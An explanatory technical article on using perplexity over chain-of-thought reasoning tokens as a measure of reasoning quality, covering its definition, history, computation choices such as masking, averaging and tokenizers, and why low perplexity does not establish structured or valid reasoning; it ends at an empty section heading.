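# Perplexity of reasoning tokens as a measure of structure in a chain of thought, and its limits

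## Reasoning tokens, likelihood and perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a piece of text. A low value means the model gave high probability to the words that occur, and a value of 1 means perfect prediction. Engineers have long used it to compare language models on ordinary prose. More recently, researchers have computed it over the reasoning a model writes before answering a question, and some take a low value as a sign that the reasoning is orderly, sound, or good.

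### From tokens to a chain of thought

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), likely continuations of "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" include "blue", "green" and "clear", but not "refrigerator". To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. To score existing text, the program runs the model over it and records the probability the model gave each token, given the ones before it.

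Many current models write intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. The tokens between the question and the final answer are the reasoning tokens, and one complete chain of thought for one problem is a trace. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as sampling twice, first the steps given the question, then the answer given the question and the steps. The steps therefore become part of the input to the answer, and the model can work out an intermediate result on one line and use it on the next. According to Li and colleagues, this significantly improves accuracy on complex problems but makes outputs longer, and parts of them may be unnecessary or irrelevant.

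The content of the trace also seems to matter. In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced the traces of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with traces from stronger models. Its score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 25.7 to between 26.3 and 31.8, depending on which model supplied the trace. The smallest gain could easily be noise, but the largest suggests that the final text draws on the reasoning before it, which is one reason to want a measure of that reasoning's quality.

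### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

Suppose that a model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next. The surprisal of that token is −ln *p*. It is 0 when *p* is 1, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Another name for the same quantity is negative log-likelihood, or NLL. Working with logarithms has a practical advantage. The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what precedes it, and for a long trace this product is vanishingly small. Surprisals simply add up. Dividing their sum by the number of tokens *N* gives the average NLL, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity:

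$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \text{PPL} = \exp(\text{NLL})$$

Here *x* is the question, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, and *y<sub>&lt;t</sub>* are the reasoning tokens before it. The logarithm can have any base, as long as the exponential uses the same one.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model answers the question "A café buys 3 boxes of 4 cakes and sells 5 cakes. How many remain?" The first line of its reasoning is "3 × 4 = 12", which we can treat as five tokens.

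| Token | Probability | Surprisal (−ln *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| × | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| = | 0.98 | 0.020 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

The surprisals add up to about 1.91 and average 0.383, so the line's perplexity is exp(0.383), or 1.47. More than four fifths of the total surprisal comes from the opening token, where the model could just as well have begun with "Each" or "First", and almost none comes from the arithmetic.

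An error can raise the perplexity of the line, but so can an unusual way of writing the correct answer. Suppose that the line ends in "13" instead, and that the model gave this token a probability of 0.005. Its surprisal is 5.30, and the perplexity of the line rises to 4.22. If the model also gave the word "twelve" a probability of 0.005, then "3 × 4 = twelve" has a perplexity of 4.22 too, even though it is correct.

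Entropy is a close relative of NLL, and the two are easy to confuse. NLL depends on the token that actually occurs. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could occur, each weighted by its probability, so it has a value before the model has drawn anything. For the position *t* and the vocabulary *V* it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the example, the last position has probabilities of 0.99 for "12" and 0.005 each for "13" and "twelve", which gives an entropy of 0.063. The entropy is the same whichever token appears, but the surprisal is 0.010 for "12" and 5.30 for either alternative. Over many tokens sampled from the model's own unmodified probabilities, the two quantities agree on average. They can still differ on a single trace, and they can differ systematically on text by another author. Studies of reasoning use both. *InfoDensity*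 (2026) averages entropy over the tokens of each reasoning step, and *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) reports both NLL and entropy for every sentence of a trace.

### The effective number of choices

People often read perplexity as an effective number of choices. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on simulating human respondents, explains that a perplexity of *k* means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing uniformly among *k* tokens. This reading is exact for a fair six-sided die, which has a perplexity of 6, but for most text it is only an intuition. In the cake example, the perplexity of 1.47 comes from one fairly open choice followed by four near-certainties, so it doesn't describe the number of options at any single step. The inverse of perplexity also isn't the chance of guessing right. If two options have probabilities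 of 0.9 and 0.1, the perplexity is 1.38 and its inverse is 0.72, but always guessing the likelier option is right 90% of the time.

Perplexity also has no universal scale, as *Mind the Gaps* points out, because it depends on the vocabulary, the subject matter and how the model splits text into tokens. That paper cites 17.5 per word as a strong result on WikiText-103, a standard collection of English text. Chains of thought tend to score far lower. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) used four Llama models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, to score chains that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had written for the AQuA set of algebra problems. All the averages fell between 1.4 and 2.0. Comparing these averages with 17.5 doesn't show how much more orderly the algebra is than the English, because the units differ (tokens rather than words) and so does the kind of text. The choice of scoring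 model and the method of averaging over problems also affect the result.

### Where the measure came from

Measuring the predictability of language goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he treated the entropy of a language as the average number of bits per letter that the most efficient encoding would need. Redundancy was the constraint that the language's statistical structure places on a text, such as the strong tendency of H to follow T. Shannon had people guess successive characters of a text and used their success to estimate the entropy of English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, according to Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*. Mahoney's own simulations suggest 1.1 or less. In terms of perplexity, Shannon's range is equivalent to a choice among 1.5 to 2.5 equally likely characters,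 compared with 27 for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space.

The term perplexity comes from speech recognition. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) credits it to Frederick Jelinek and colleagues in 1977. They wanted to measure how difficult a recognition task was. Vocabulary size was a poor guide because a system may know a thousand words but have only a handful of plausible candidates at any given moment. Perplexity took into account how probable each word was. It then became the standard measure for language models, although by the late 1990s speech researchers had learned that a model with much lower perplexity did not always make fewer recognition errors.

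### The inference from low perplexity to good reasoning

Applied to a chain of thought, the case for reading low perplexity as a good sign seems to need three premises:

1. Lower perplexity means that the reasoning is more predictable.
2. More predictable reasoning is more structured.
3. More structured reasoning is more coherent, more often correct, or more faithful to what produced the answer.

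Lower perplexity means, almost by definition, that the reasoning is more predictable to the model that scores it. That predictable reasoning is also structured is a substantive claim. It is nearly trivial if "structured" means statistically regular, as in Shannon's work, but it needs evidence if the word means that later steps depend on earlier ones. *Mind the Gaps* illustrates the easier converse, that a structured format can make reasoning predictable. Its model writes a short chain of emotional states before each answer, in a format so narrow that few tokens are plausible at any point, so a well-trained model can reach a low perplexity. This does not show that predictability always comes from structure. The last premise combines three claims, some of which could be true and others false.

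Papers rarely set out this argument and tend to infer quality directly from low perplexity. *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) trains a model to judge which of two answers to a question is better. The model writes many judgements of each pair, each with its own chain of thought, and the researchers compute the perplexity of each chain. They say that a low value shows higher confidence in the sequence, "suggesting a more coherent and fluent output", and so they use perplexity to quantify the quality and coherence of the chains.

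The details of their method do not fit this rationale well. Zhao and colleagues turn perplexity into a score, exp(−PPL/τ), where τ is a constant, so lower perplexity gives a higher score. They then sort the judgements into four levels, according to whether the score clears a threshold and whether the verdict agrees with the label in the data. One level, "strong reject", is for chains with a high score and a wrong verdict, so the scheme already allows for confident chains that reach wrong verdicts. During training, pairs of judgements count for more when their levels are further apart. This weighting raised the trained model's accuracy from 66.2% to 83.9%. The gain is large, but it does not show that low-perplexity chains are more coherent, because the experiment measured only the accuracy of verdicts and the weighting also gives extra weight to low-perplexity wrong judgements as examples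 to avoid.

*OPERA* contains an even more direct version of the inference. Jiang and colleagues wanted training traces for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, which have no single correct answer. Whenever the model writes a reflective phrase such as "wait" or "let me think", their procedure generates several candidate continuations and keeps the one that gives the whole sequence the lowest perplexity. They call this "the most statistically probable and thus logically consistent progression". The step from "probable" to "logically consistent" relies on both the second and third premises. The complete method raised the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 18.47 to 40.97, but it also included further training with other rewards, so the gain doesn't show whether the selected continuations were more logical.

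High perplexity has also been treated as a sign of worse text. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) examines COCONUT, a technique in which a model reasons through internal vectors instead of written words. A model fine-tuned with COCONUT produced text with substantially higher perplexity, which the paper interprets as a sign that the technique can degrade "fluency or coherence". These are different properties, and the wording doesn't specify which one got worse.

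Part of the appeal of perplexity is that it requires only token probabilities, with no need for labels or a judge. This is presumably why *ExGRPO* (2025) describes it as a "lightweight metric" for estimating the quality of a chain of thought. Correct answers and external checkers are often expensive or impractical to obtain, as *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) notes in explaining why researchers have turned to models' own confidence as a training signal. A second language model can grade the reasoning instead, but Jiang and colleagues, who still use such judges to evaluate their own results, note that these models favour text that resembles their own style and that their verdicts change with the order of the candidates.

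Scoring also doesn't require generating new text. In *NOVER* (2025), a training method for reasoning models, scoring takes only about 5% of total training time. However, *NOVER* uses "reasoning perplexity" to mean the perplexity of the correct answer given the reasoning, adjusted for the length of the reasoning. This measures how much a trace helps a model predict the correct answer. Unlike the perplexity of the reasoning tokens themselves, it can be computed only when that answer is known. A trace can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

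### Coherence, validity, correctness and faithfulness

Low perplexity might indicate several distinct qualities, which authors name inconsistently. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) separate most of them in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. A trace is coherent if each step follows understandably from what precedes it, with nothing missing or irrelevant. It is valid if each step is logically correct given the question and the earlier steps, correct if the final answer is right, and faithful if the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that many authors also call a text "faithful" if it agrees with the question and the preceding steps, which overlaps with validity.

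In the earlier example of the café with 3 boxes of 4 cakes that sells 5, a model might write, "3 boxes of 4 cakes make 13 cakes. The café sells 5, and 13 − 5 = 7. The answer is 7." This trace is coherent, since a reader can see where every number comes from and why it is there. It is also correct, because 7 cakes remain. But it is not valid, because both calculations are wrong and the errors happen to cancel out. If the model instead writes only "12 − 5 = 7, so the answer is 7," the trace is valid and correct but less coherent, because it doesn't explain where the 12 comes from. Lee and Hockenmaier use a similar case, a step that adds an unexplained 42 to 16. They also cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

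Nobody can tell from the text whether the trace with two cancelling errors is faithful. The model may have made two errors that happened to cancel, or it may have reached 7 by another route and written sums that lead there. Li and colleagues describe experiments in which other researchers probed and altered models' internal states to find out when the models reach an answer. The models had reached it before the chain of thought began on simple subproblems, but worked it out along the way on complex multi-step problems.

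## How perplexity is computed over held-out reasoning

To test whether low perplexity goes with any of these four qualities, researchers need a reproducible figure. The formula leaves several choices open, including who writes the traces, which model scores them, which tokens to include and how to average over traces of different lengths. These choices can change the result, sometimes enough to reverse a comparison between two models.

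### The procedure

1. Choose held-out problems, which are problems outside the training data of the models under comparison.
2. Obtain one or more traces for each problem, from a model or from people.
3. Put the question and the trace into the scorer's chat template, the layout of markers that separates the user's text from the model's reply.
4. Run the scorer once over the whole text, in a single forward pass, to get the probability of every token.
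5. Mask the question, the template's markers and the final answer, so that only the reasoning tokens count.
6. Add up the NLL of the reasoning tokens.
7. Divide the sum by the number of reasoning tokens and take the exponential.

Some models cannot be used as the scorer. *Landscape of Thoughts* left out GPT-4 and Gemini because their developers do not publicly support this kind of scoring.

Masking a token means leaving it out of the sum and the count while keeping it as context for later tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* labels masked tokens −100 so that the loss calculation skips them. The library then returns the average loss over the remaining tokens. When several pieces of text are combined, their averages must be weighted by token count, or short pieces will count too much. Masking the final answer has the same effect as cutting it off, since the model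 computes each token's probability only from earlier tokens. But in many traces the answer also appears before the end ("so 7 cakes remain"), and that sentence is still included in the perplexity.

Whether to use the chat template is more contentious. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, recommends raw text without a template because role markers and special tokens would distort the result. This makes sense for encyclopedia articles, but a reasoning model normally writes its traces inside a template, so removing it means scoring the text under conditions in which the model would not have written it. Keeping the template as context and masking its markers excludes them from the score, but they still affect the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

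The scorer's settings also affect perplexity. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka advises turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and using the model's original probabilities rather than the adjusted ones that programs often use to sample text.

### Three experiments called perplexity

Researchers use this procedure in three experiments, which answer different questions.

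| Experiment | Who writes the traces | Who scores them | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trace perplexity | The same author for every comparison | Each model under comparison | The model fits these traces well |
| Self-scored perplexity | Each model under comparison | The model that wrote them | The model is confident in its own text |
| Reference-scored perplexity | Each model under comparison | One fixed model | The text is conventional by the scorer's standards |

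Fixed-trace perplexity is the classical held-out test. Researchers collect reference traces, such as worked solutions written by people, and compute each model's perplexity on the same text. This measures how well each model predicts the traces, but it doesn't describe the reasoning the model would write itself.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) computes self-scored perplexity from the tokens a model has just sampled, so no reference text is needed. The paper reports it with a minus sign, so larger values mean higher confidence.

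*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses reference-scored perplexity to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check finds its answer correct. A base model and its RLVR-trained version each wrote 16 responses to two problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the base model scored them all. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. The paper concludes that the base model was already likely to produce such solutions.

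Other papers interpret the same kind of measurement differently. *SAGE* (2026) also uses two AIME problems, with 64 responses from each of several models, and treats high perplexity under the base model as a welcome sign that training has preserved unusual lines of reasoning. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) uses a fixed scorer to track changes in writing style during training. All three papers measure how far a text departs from what the scorer would tend to write, and none takes a low value to mean that the reasoning is coherent.

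Reference-scored perplexity and fixed-trace perplexity can also move in opposite directions during a single training run. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sampled 16 traces per problem and tracked their perplexity through RLVR. Reference-scored perplexity fell because the trained model's new traces became more predictable to the base model. Fixed-trace perplexity rose because the base model's original solutions, both correct and incorrect, became less predictable to the model in training.

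### Self-scored NLL as entropy

Self-scored perplexity has a simple interpretation when the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, a setting known as temperature 1. By the chain rule of probability, the total NLL of a trace is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and the expected surprisal at each position is the entropy *H<sub>t</sub>*. Averaging over all the traces *y* that the model could write for the question *x* gives

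$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[-\ln p(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\sum_{t} -\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\Big[\sum_{t} H_t\Big] = H(Y \mid x)$$

The left-hand side is the definition of the entropy over whole traces, −Σ *p*(*y*|*x*) ln *p*(*y*|*x*). The equality holds only if the sum includes the marker that ends the trace, because the model also assigns a probability to stopping. Dividing the entropy by the expected number of tokens gives the per-token NLL that a large sample approaches if every token has equal weight.

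Self-scored perplexity measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the traces it could write. A model that always writes the same trace has an entropy of 0 and a self-scored perplexity of 1, even if the trace is nonsense.

The same reasoning extends to the other two experiments. If an author *a* writes the traces and a scorer *s* scores them, the expected total NLL is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim a}\big[-\ln s(y \mid x)\big] = H(a) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(a \,\|\, s)$$

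The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise from using the scorer's probabilities instead of the author's. It is zero if the two agree and is never negative. With fixed traces, the author's entropy is the same for every scorer, so differences in total NLL reflect only how well each scorer fits the traces. In self-scoring, the author is the scorer, so only entropy remains. Reference-scored perplexity combines both terms, so a model's traces can have low perplexity because the model is very repetitive or because it writes like the scorer, and perplexity alone doesn't show which.

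Many experiments sample at a temperature *T* below 1. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. In the earlier case of two options with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected NLL is 0.325 and the perplexity is 1.38 at temperature 1. With the same model at temperature 0.5, the program draws the more likely token about 98.8% of the time. The expected NLL of what it draws is then 0.132 under the original probabilities, for a perplexity of 1.14. Under the rescaled probabilities, the perplexity is 1.07.

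A lower temperature cannot raise the expected NLL at a given position if the preceding text is the same. Over a whole trace the effect is less certain, because different early tokens lead to different continuations. Researchers can also use temperature to set entropy. In one test from the 2025 paper on reinforcement learning, they raised the temperature of an RLVR-trained model until its output entropy matched that of the base model at 0.6. Self-scored values are therefore hard to compare unless the sampling settings match, and anyone reusing probabilities saved during generation needs to know whether the software recorded them before or after sharpening.

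### Averaging over traces

Suppose trace A has 100 reasoning tokens with a mean NLL of 1.0, and trace B has 900 tokens with a mean NLL of 0.2. There are at least three ways to combine them.

- Token-weighted perplexity divides the total NLL by the total number of tokens. The total is 100 + 180 = 280 over 1,000 tokens, and exp(0.28) is 1.32.
- The geometric mean over traces gives both traces equal weight. The average of 1.0 and 0.2 is 0.6, and exp(0.6) is 1.82.
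- The arithmetic mean of the two perplexities, exp(1.0) = 2.72 and exp(0.2) = 1.22, is 1.97.

The choice can also reverse a ranking. If another model writes traces of the same lengths with mean NLLs of 0.7 and 0.3, its token-weighted perplexity is worse (1.40 versus 1.32), but its geometric mean is better (1.65 versus 1.82).

The UK AISI software offers both token-weighted perplexity and the geometric mean of per-trace perplexities. Token weighting is appropriate for describing the typical reasoning token. The geometric mean weights every trace equally, so it is better for describing the typical trace. The arithmetic mean of perplexities is harder to justify because exponentiating before averaging lets a few very surprising traces dominate the result.

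Outputs differ greatly in length. In *JudgeRLVR*, the baseline model's outputs averaged 6,700 tokens on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 33,800 on the harder BeyondAIME. A token-weighted average over both sets would count a typical BeyondAIME output about five times as much as a typical MATH500 output. Training with the paper's method reduced the MATH500 average to 2,000 tokens, so training can change the weights as well as the NLLs.

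*Landscape of Thoughts* defines perplexity for each "thought", a unit such as a sentence, given everything before it. Averaging over thoughts gives a three-word remark as much weight as a long calculation. If there are several traces per problem, researchers also have to decide whether to average within each problem first. If they don't, problems with more usable traces will count more.

### Tokenizers and bits per byte

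A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and different models often use different ones. In the earlier café example, the line "3 × 4 = 12" had five tokens, a total surprisal of 1.91 and a perplexity of 1.47. If another model splits "12" into "1" and "2" but gives the whole line the same probability, the total is still 1.91. That total is now divided by six tokens instead of five, so the perplexity falls to 1.38 even though the second model predicts the line no better than the first.

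The usual remedy is to divide by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, because the tokenizer doesn't affect that number. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from the mean NLL per token, where dividing by ln 2 turns natural logarithms into bits:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}} \times \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2}$$

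The line is 11 bytes long in UTF-8, which uses two bytes for "×" and one for each other character. Both models therefore score 0.25 bits per byte.

This doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) demonstrates the remaining effect with untrained models that give every token in their vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token but reduces the number of tokens the text needs, and these two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, compared with 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian.

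Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined models with the same number of layers, trained on the same documents, but with 85 different tokenizers. On the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, bits per byte on the problems and reference answers correlated at −0.30 with the models' scores, accounting for less than a tenth of the variation. The untrained models are an extreme case, and the size of the distortion for trained reasoning models is unclear. Bits per byte still corrects the crude error in the café example. An experiment with one fixed scorer largely avoids the problem, because the same tokenizer splits every trace.

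### The question and the context window

Perplexity can be computed with or without the question as context. In the café example, the probability of opening with "3" was 0.20 because the question mentions 3 boxes. Suppose that without the question the probability of "3" falls to 0.01 and that of "4" to 0.05, while "×", "=" and "12" stay the same. The line's perplexity then rises from 1.47 to 4.81. Including the question changes the measure from how ordinary the text is in general to how predictable it is as a response to this problem. If the question's tokens also count toward the score, the result mixes the predictability of the question with that of the reasoning.

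Evaluation software often has separate functions for these cases. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the likelihood of an output given an input from perplexity over an entire dataset. The UK AISI software makes a similar distinction. Its function for scoring only the end of a text counts just the last token unless the user specifies a length, so an analyst who overlooked this default would report the perplexity of each trace's last token.

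Long traces may also exceed the scorer's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The simplest solution is to cut the text into separate chunks, but then the tokens at the start of each chunk have little or no context. Hugging Face demonstrates the effect with GPT-2 Large, which has a window of 1,024 tokens. On the WikiText-2 collection, separate chunks gave a perplexity of 19.44, while overlapping windows that advanced 512 tokens at a time gave 16.44. Each token must still count only once when windows overlap.

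### The same traces under four scorers

*Landscape of Thoughts* tested how much the choice of scorer matters. Four Llama models scored the same chains of thought, which the 70-billion-parameter model had written for algebra problems. The paper lists chains with correct and wrong final answers separately.

| Scorer | Average perplexity, correct answers | Average perplexity, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
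| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.56 | 1.42 |

The paper describes these values, which range from 1.4 to 2.0, as similar and takes them as some support for comparing perplexity across models elsewhere in the study, where each model scores its own chains. But perplexities this close to 1 make relative differences in NLL look smaller than they are. For the chains with wrong answers, the largest model's perplexity of 1.42 corresponds to an NLL of 0.35 per token and the smallest model's 1.96 corresponds to 0.67, almost twice as high for the same text.

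The choice of scorer also changes the comparison between the columns. The 1B model gave the chains with wrong answers a clearly higher perplexity, the 3B model hardly distinguished the two groups, and the two larger models gave the wrong ones a lower perplexity. A researcher with only the 1B model would have reached the opposite conclusion from one with only the 70B model. The table has no error bars, so some of these differences may be noise.

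The 70B model wrote the chains, so its row is self-scored. It has the lowest value in both columns, as we would expect from the divergence term, although the sampling temperature and the split by answer could also affect this. The study also found that larger models had lower perplexity on their own chains. Some of that decline may come from the change of scorer, since the 70B model also gave lower values than the smaller models when all scored the same text.

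### Choosing which traces count

Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model may write, and a trace that reaches the limit stops in the middle. Dropping these traces removes the longest attempts, which often belong to the hardest problems, while keeping them leaves the missing endings out of the average. *Landscape of Thoughts* found that perplexity increased as reasoning progressed on all four of its datasets, so cutting off the endings there would have made the average too low. *JudgeRLVR* allowed up to 65,536 tokens, nearly twice its highest average output length, but an average doesn't show how many outputs reached the limit.

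Keeping only traces with correct answers also changes the result. When the 70B Llama model scored its own chains, those with correct answers had an average perplexity of 1.56, and the rest averaged 1.42. The filter also changes the mix of problems, because easy problems yield more correct traces. If one model solves 80 of 100 problems and another solves 40, their filtered averages cover different sets of problems. Comparing only the problems that both models solve is fairer, but it leaves out the harder ones.

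Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in training data, can lower perplexity through memorisation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) studied models trained with rewards that don't track whether the answer is right. For a Qwen model, the perplexity of the answers fell on benchmarks that the paper considers contaminated, including MATH-500 and AIME, but stayed high on LiveMathBench, which it considers clean. Llama and OLMo models showed no comparable fall. These figures concern answers rather than reasoning tokens, but a model could memorise a published solution in the same way. In an experiment with a fixed scorer, the problems need to be new to the scorer as well as to the models that write the traces. (Training and writing style can lower perplexity without any contamination, too.)

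### Confidence intervals

The number of problems limits the precision of an average over reasoning tokens much more than the number of tokens does, because the tokens in a trace depend on one another and traces for the same problem tend to be similar. An average over hundreds of thousands of tokens can therefore be less precise than it looks.

Suppose an experiment has 50 problems with 10 traces each, every trace is 1,000 tokens long, and the mean NLL over all tokens is 0.30, which is a perplexity of 1.35. If the surprisal of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 0.8, treating all 500,000 tokens as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.347 to 1.353. If the averages for the 50 problems have a standard deviation of 0.15, an interval computed from those averages is 1.29 to 1.41, which is almost 20 times as wide.

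Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that pooling several answers to one question gives the wrong standard error for a benchmark score, because the answers are not independent draws. Accounting for shared passages made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage.

A bootstrap over problems is a convenient way to compute the interval for perplexity. The analyst draws 50 problems at random from the original 50, with replacement, and includes all the traces for each problem drawn. The analyst recomputes the perplexity, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but it is useful here because token-weighted perplexity is the exponential of a ratio between two totals that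 both vary from sample to sample. To compare two models on the same problems, the analyst should use the same draw for both and compute the difference each time. This removes much of the noise caused by some problems being harder than others.

Sampling more traces per problem reduces the variance of the average, but only up to a limit. In Miller's example, with right-or-wrong scores and evenly spread difficulty, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because that changes the behaviour under study.

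*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard confidence intervals, including those that account for related questions, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. A bootstrap over a handful of problems has a similar weakness, because it can only resample those same problems. The experiments with two AIME problems show how the measure behaved on those two, but 16 or even 64 responses to each provide little evidence about mathematics problems in general.

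### What a report needs to state

*Lessons from the Trenches* notes that papers often leave out small implementation decisions behind their evaluations. For the perplexity of reasoning tokens, readers need at least the following:

- the number and source of the problems, and any checks for contamination in both the scorer and the models that wrote the traces
- the author of the traces, the temperature and other sampling settings, the number of traces per problem and the length limit
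- the treatment of unfinished traces and wrong answers, with the number of traces left out
- the exact scorer and its tokenizer, the template, the context window, and whether the question was part of the context
- which tokens counted, including any markers at the start and end of the reasoning
- the method of averaging, with trace lengths and, if tokenizers differ, bits per byte
- a confidence interval and the unit of resampling

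A short version, with invented figures, might read: "The model's token-weighted perplexity on its own reasoning was 1.35 (95% interval 1.29 to 1.41, from resampling the 50 problems). We sampled 10 traces per problem at temperature 1 and scored only the reasoning tokens, with the question and chat template as context. We included traces with wrong answers, and no trace reached the limit of 32,000 tokens."

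## Predictable and structured are different properties

Suppose an experiment follows all of this advice and finds lower perplexity in one model's traces than in another's. Whether those traces are also more structured, as premise 2 claims, depends on what "structured" means.

The idea that low perplexity indicates structured reasoning probably comes partly from the older use of perplexity to compare models. Li and colleagues write that perplexity reflects a model's "ability to capture the statistical structure of language". This is reasonable when several models score the same text, but researchers who use perplexity to judge reasoning are comparing different texts. A text can be easy to predict because it is highly organised or because it has very little content.

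### Three senses of "structured"

In the weakest sense, a structured trace follows a fixed surface template, with numbered steps, a stock phrase at the start of each, and "Therefore, the answer is" at the end. Perplexity directly reflects this template, as in the *Mind the Gaps* example, regardless of the content between the stock phrases.

"Structured" can also mean that early text in a trace changes the probabilities of text much later on. If the second line defines *n* as the number of cakes, *n* becomes more likely on the twentieth. Perplexity reflects this too, as long as the scorer can use the earlier text, but the final figure mixes this effect with every other reason for low surprisal.

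For reasoning, the most important sense of "structure" is a graph of inferences, in which later claims rest on earlier ones. In the café problem, "12 − 5 = 7" rests on "3 × 4 = 12". Perplexity reflects this graph only indirectly. A scorer that favors repeated numbers will give the second "12" a high probability whether or not its predictions reflect the multiplication. If the trace contains "3 × 4 = 13" and continues with "13 − 5", the first "13" is surprising but the second may be predictable. The second line still depends on the first just as much, even though the first is wrong.

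### A coin and a copied bit

Two simple sequences show how far predictability and dependence can come apart. The first comes from a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, with every flip independent of the others. Its entropy in bits per flip is

$$H = -0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286$$

and its perplexity is 2<sup>0.286</sup>, or 1.22. No part of the sequence depends on any other. Anyone could reorder the flips or replace half of them with new ones, and the result would be just as typical of the coin.

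The other sequence consists of pairs of bits. A fair coin decides the first bit of each pair and the second bit copies it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. A scorer given the rule and the pair boundaries assigns 1 bit of surprisal to each first bit and 0 to each second bit. The average is 0.5 bits per symbol, and the perplexity is 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or 1.41.

So the sequence with a rule connecting its parts has the higher perplexity. The coin sequence has lower perplexity only because one outcome is so common. The comparison is still fair, because reasoning traces also differ in how often they use each word, and a trace full of common words has the same advantage as the biased coin.

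The dependence does show up if we take away the scorer's access to earlier symbols. The perplexity of the biased coin stays at 1.22, but that of the copied bits rises from 1.41 to 2, because each bit on its own looks like a fair flip. We can detect the organisation from the gap between 1.41 and 2, but not from 1.41 alone.

### Repetition, unfamiliar notation and shuffled steps

Similar cases are easy to construct for reasoning. Imagine a trace that consists of the line "3 × 4 = 12" written 50 times. The first copy has a total surprisal of 1.91, as calculated earlier. If the scorer gives every later token a probability of 0.99, the whole trace of 250 tokens has a perplexity of 1.02. It follows a perfect template and each copy depends on the ones before it, but nothing after the first line is an inference. (Real models do sometimes get stuck in loops like this.)

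Rewriting a sound proof in a notation the scorer has never seen, with an invented symbol for every digit and operation, doesn't change which claims rest on which, so the graph of inferences stays the same. But the perplexity will be much higher, at least until the scorer has seen enough of the symbols to predict how they are used. Crutchfield and Feldman's *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* states the general principle that regularities an observer misses appear as randomness.

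A milder version of this may occur with human reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared steps from math solutions written by people and by language models, and all three scorers gave the human steps higher perplexity. Rewriting the human solutions in a different style didn't close the gap. On a related measure, based on the scorer's highest next-token probability, Qwen3-8B gave 0.327 to the model-written steps, 0.110 to the human ones and 0.060 to the restyled ones. The human solutions may be less orderly, or they may take routes that the scorers rarely encounter. Either could explain the higher perplexity.

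Perplexity tracks structure better when we shuffle the steps of a proof. The claims and nearly all the tokens stay the same, but some steps now use results that haven't appeared yet. Those steps should be harder for a good scoring model to predict, so perplexity should rise as the order breaks down. But the shuffled proof may still have a lower perplexity than an intact proof in unfamiliar notation, so we can't reliably tell which proof is more structured by comparing their perplexities.

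### Excess entropy and statistical complexity

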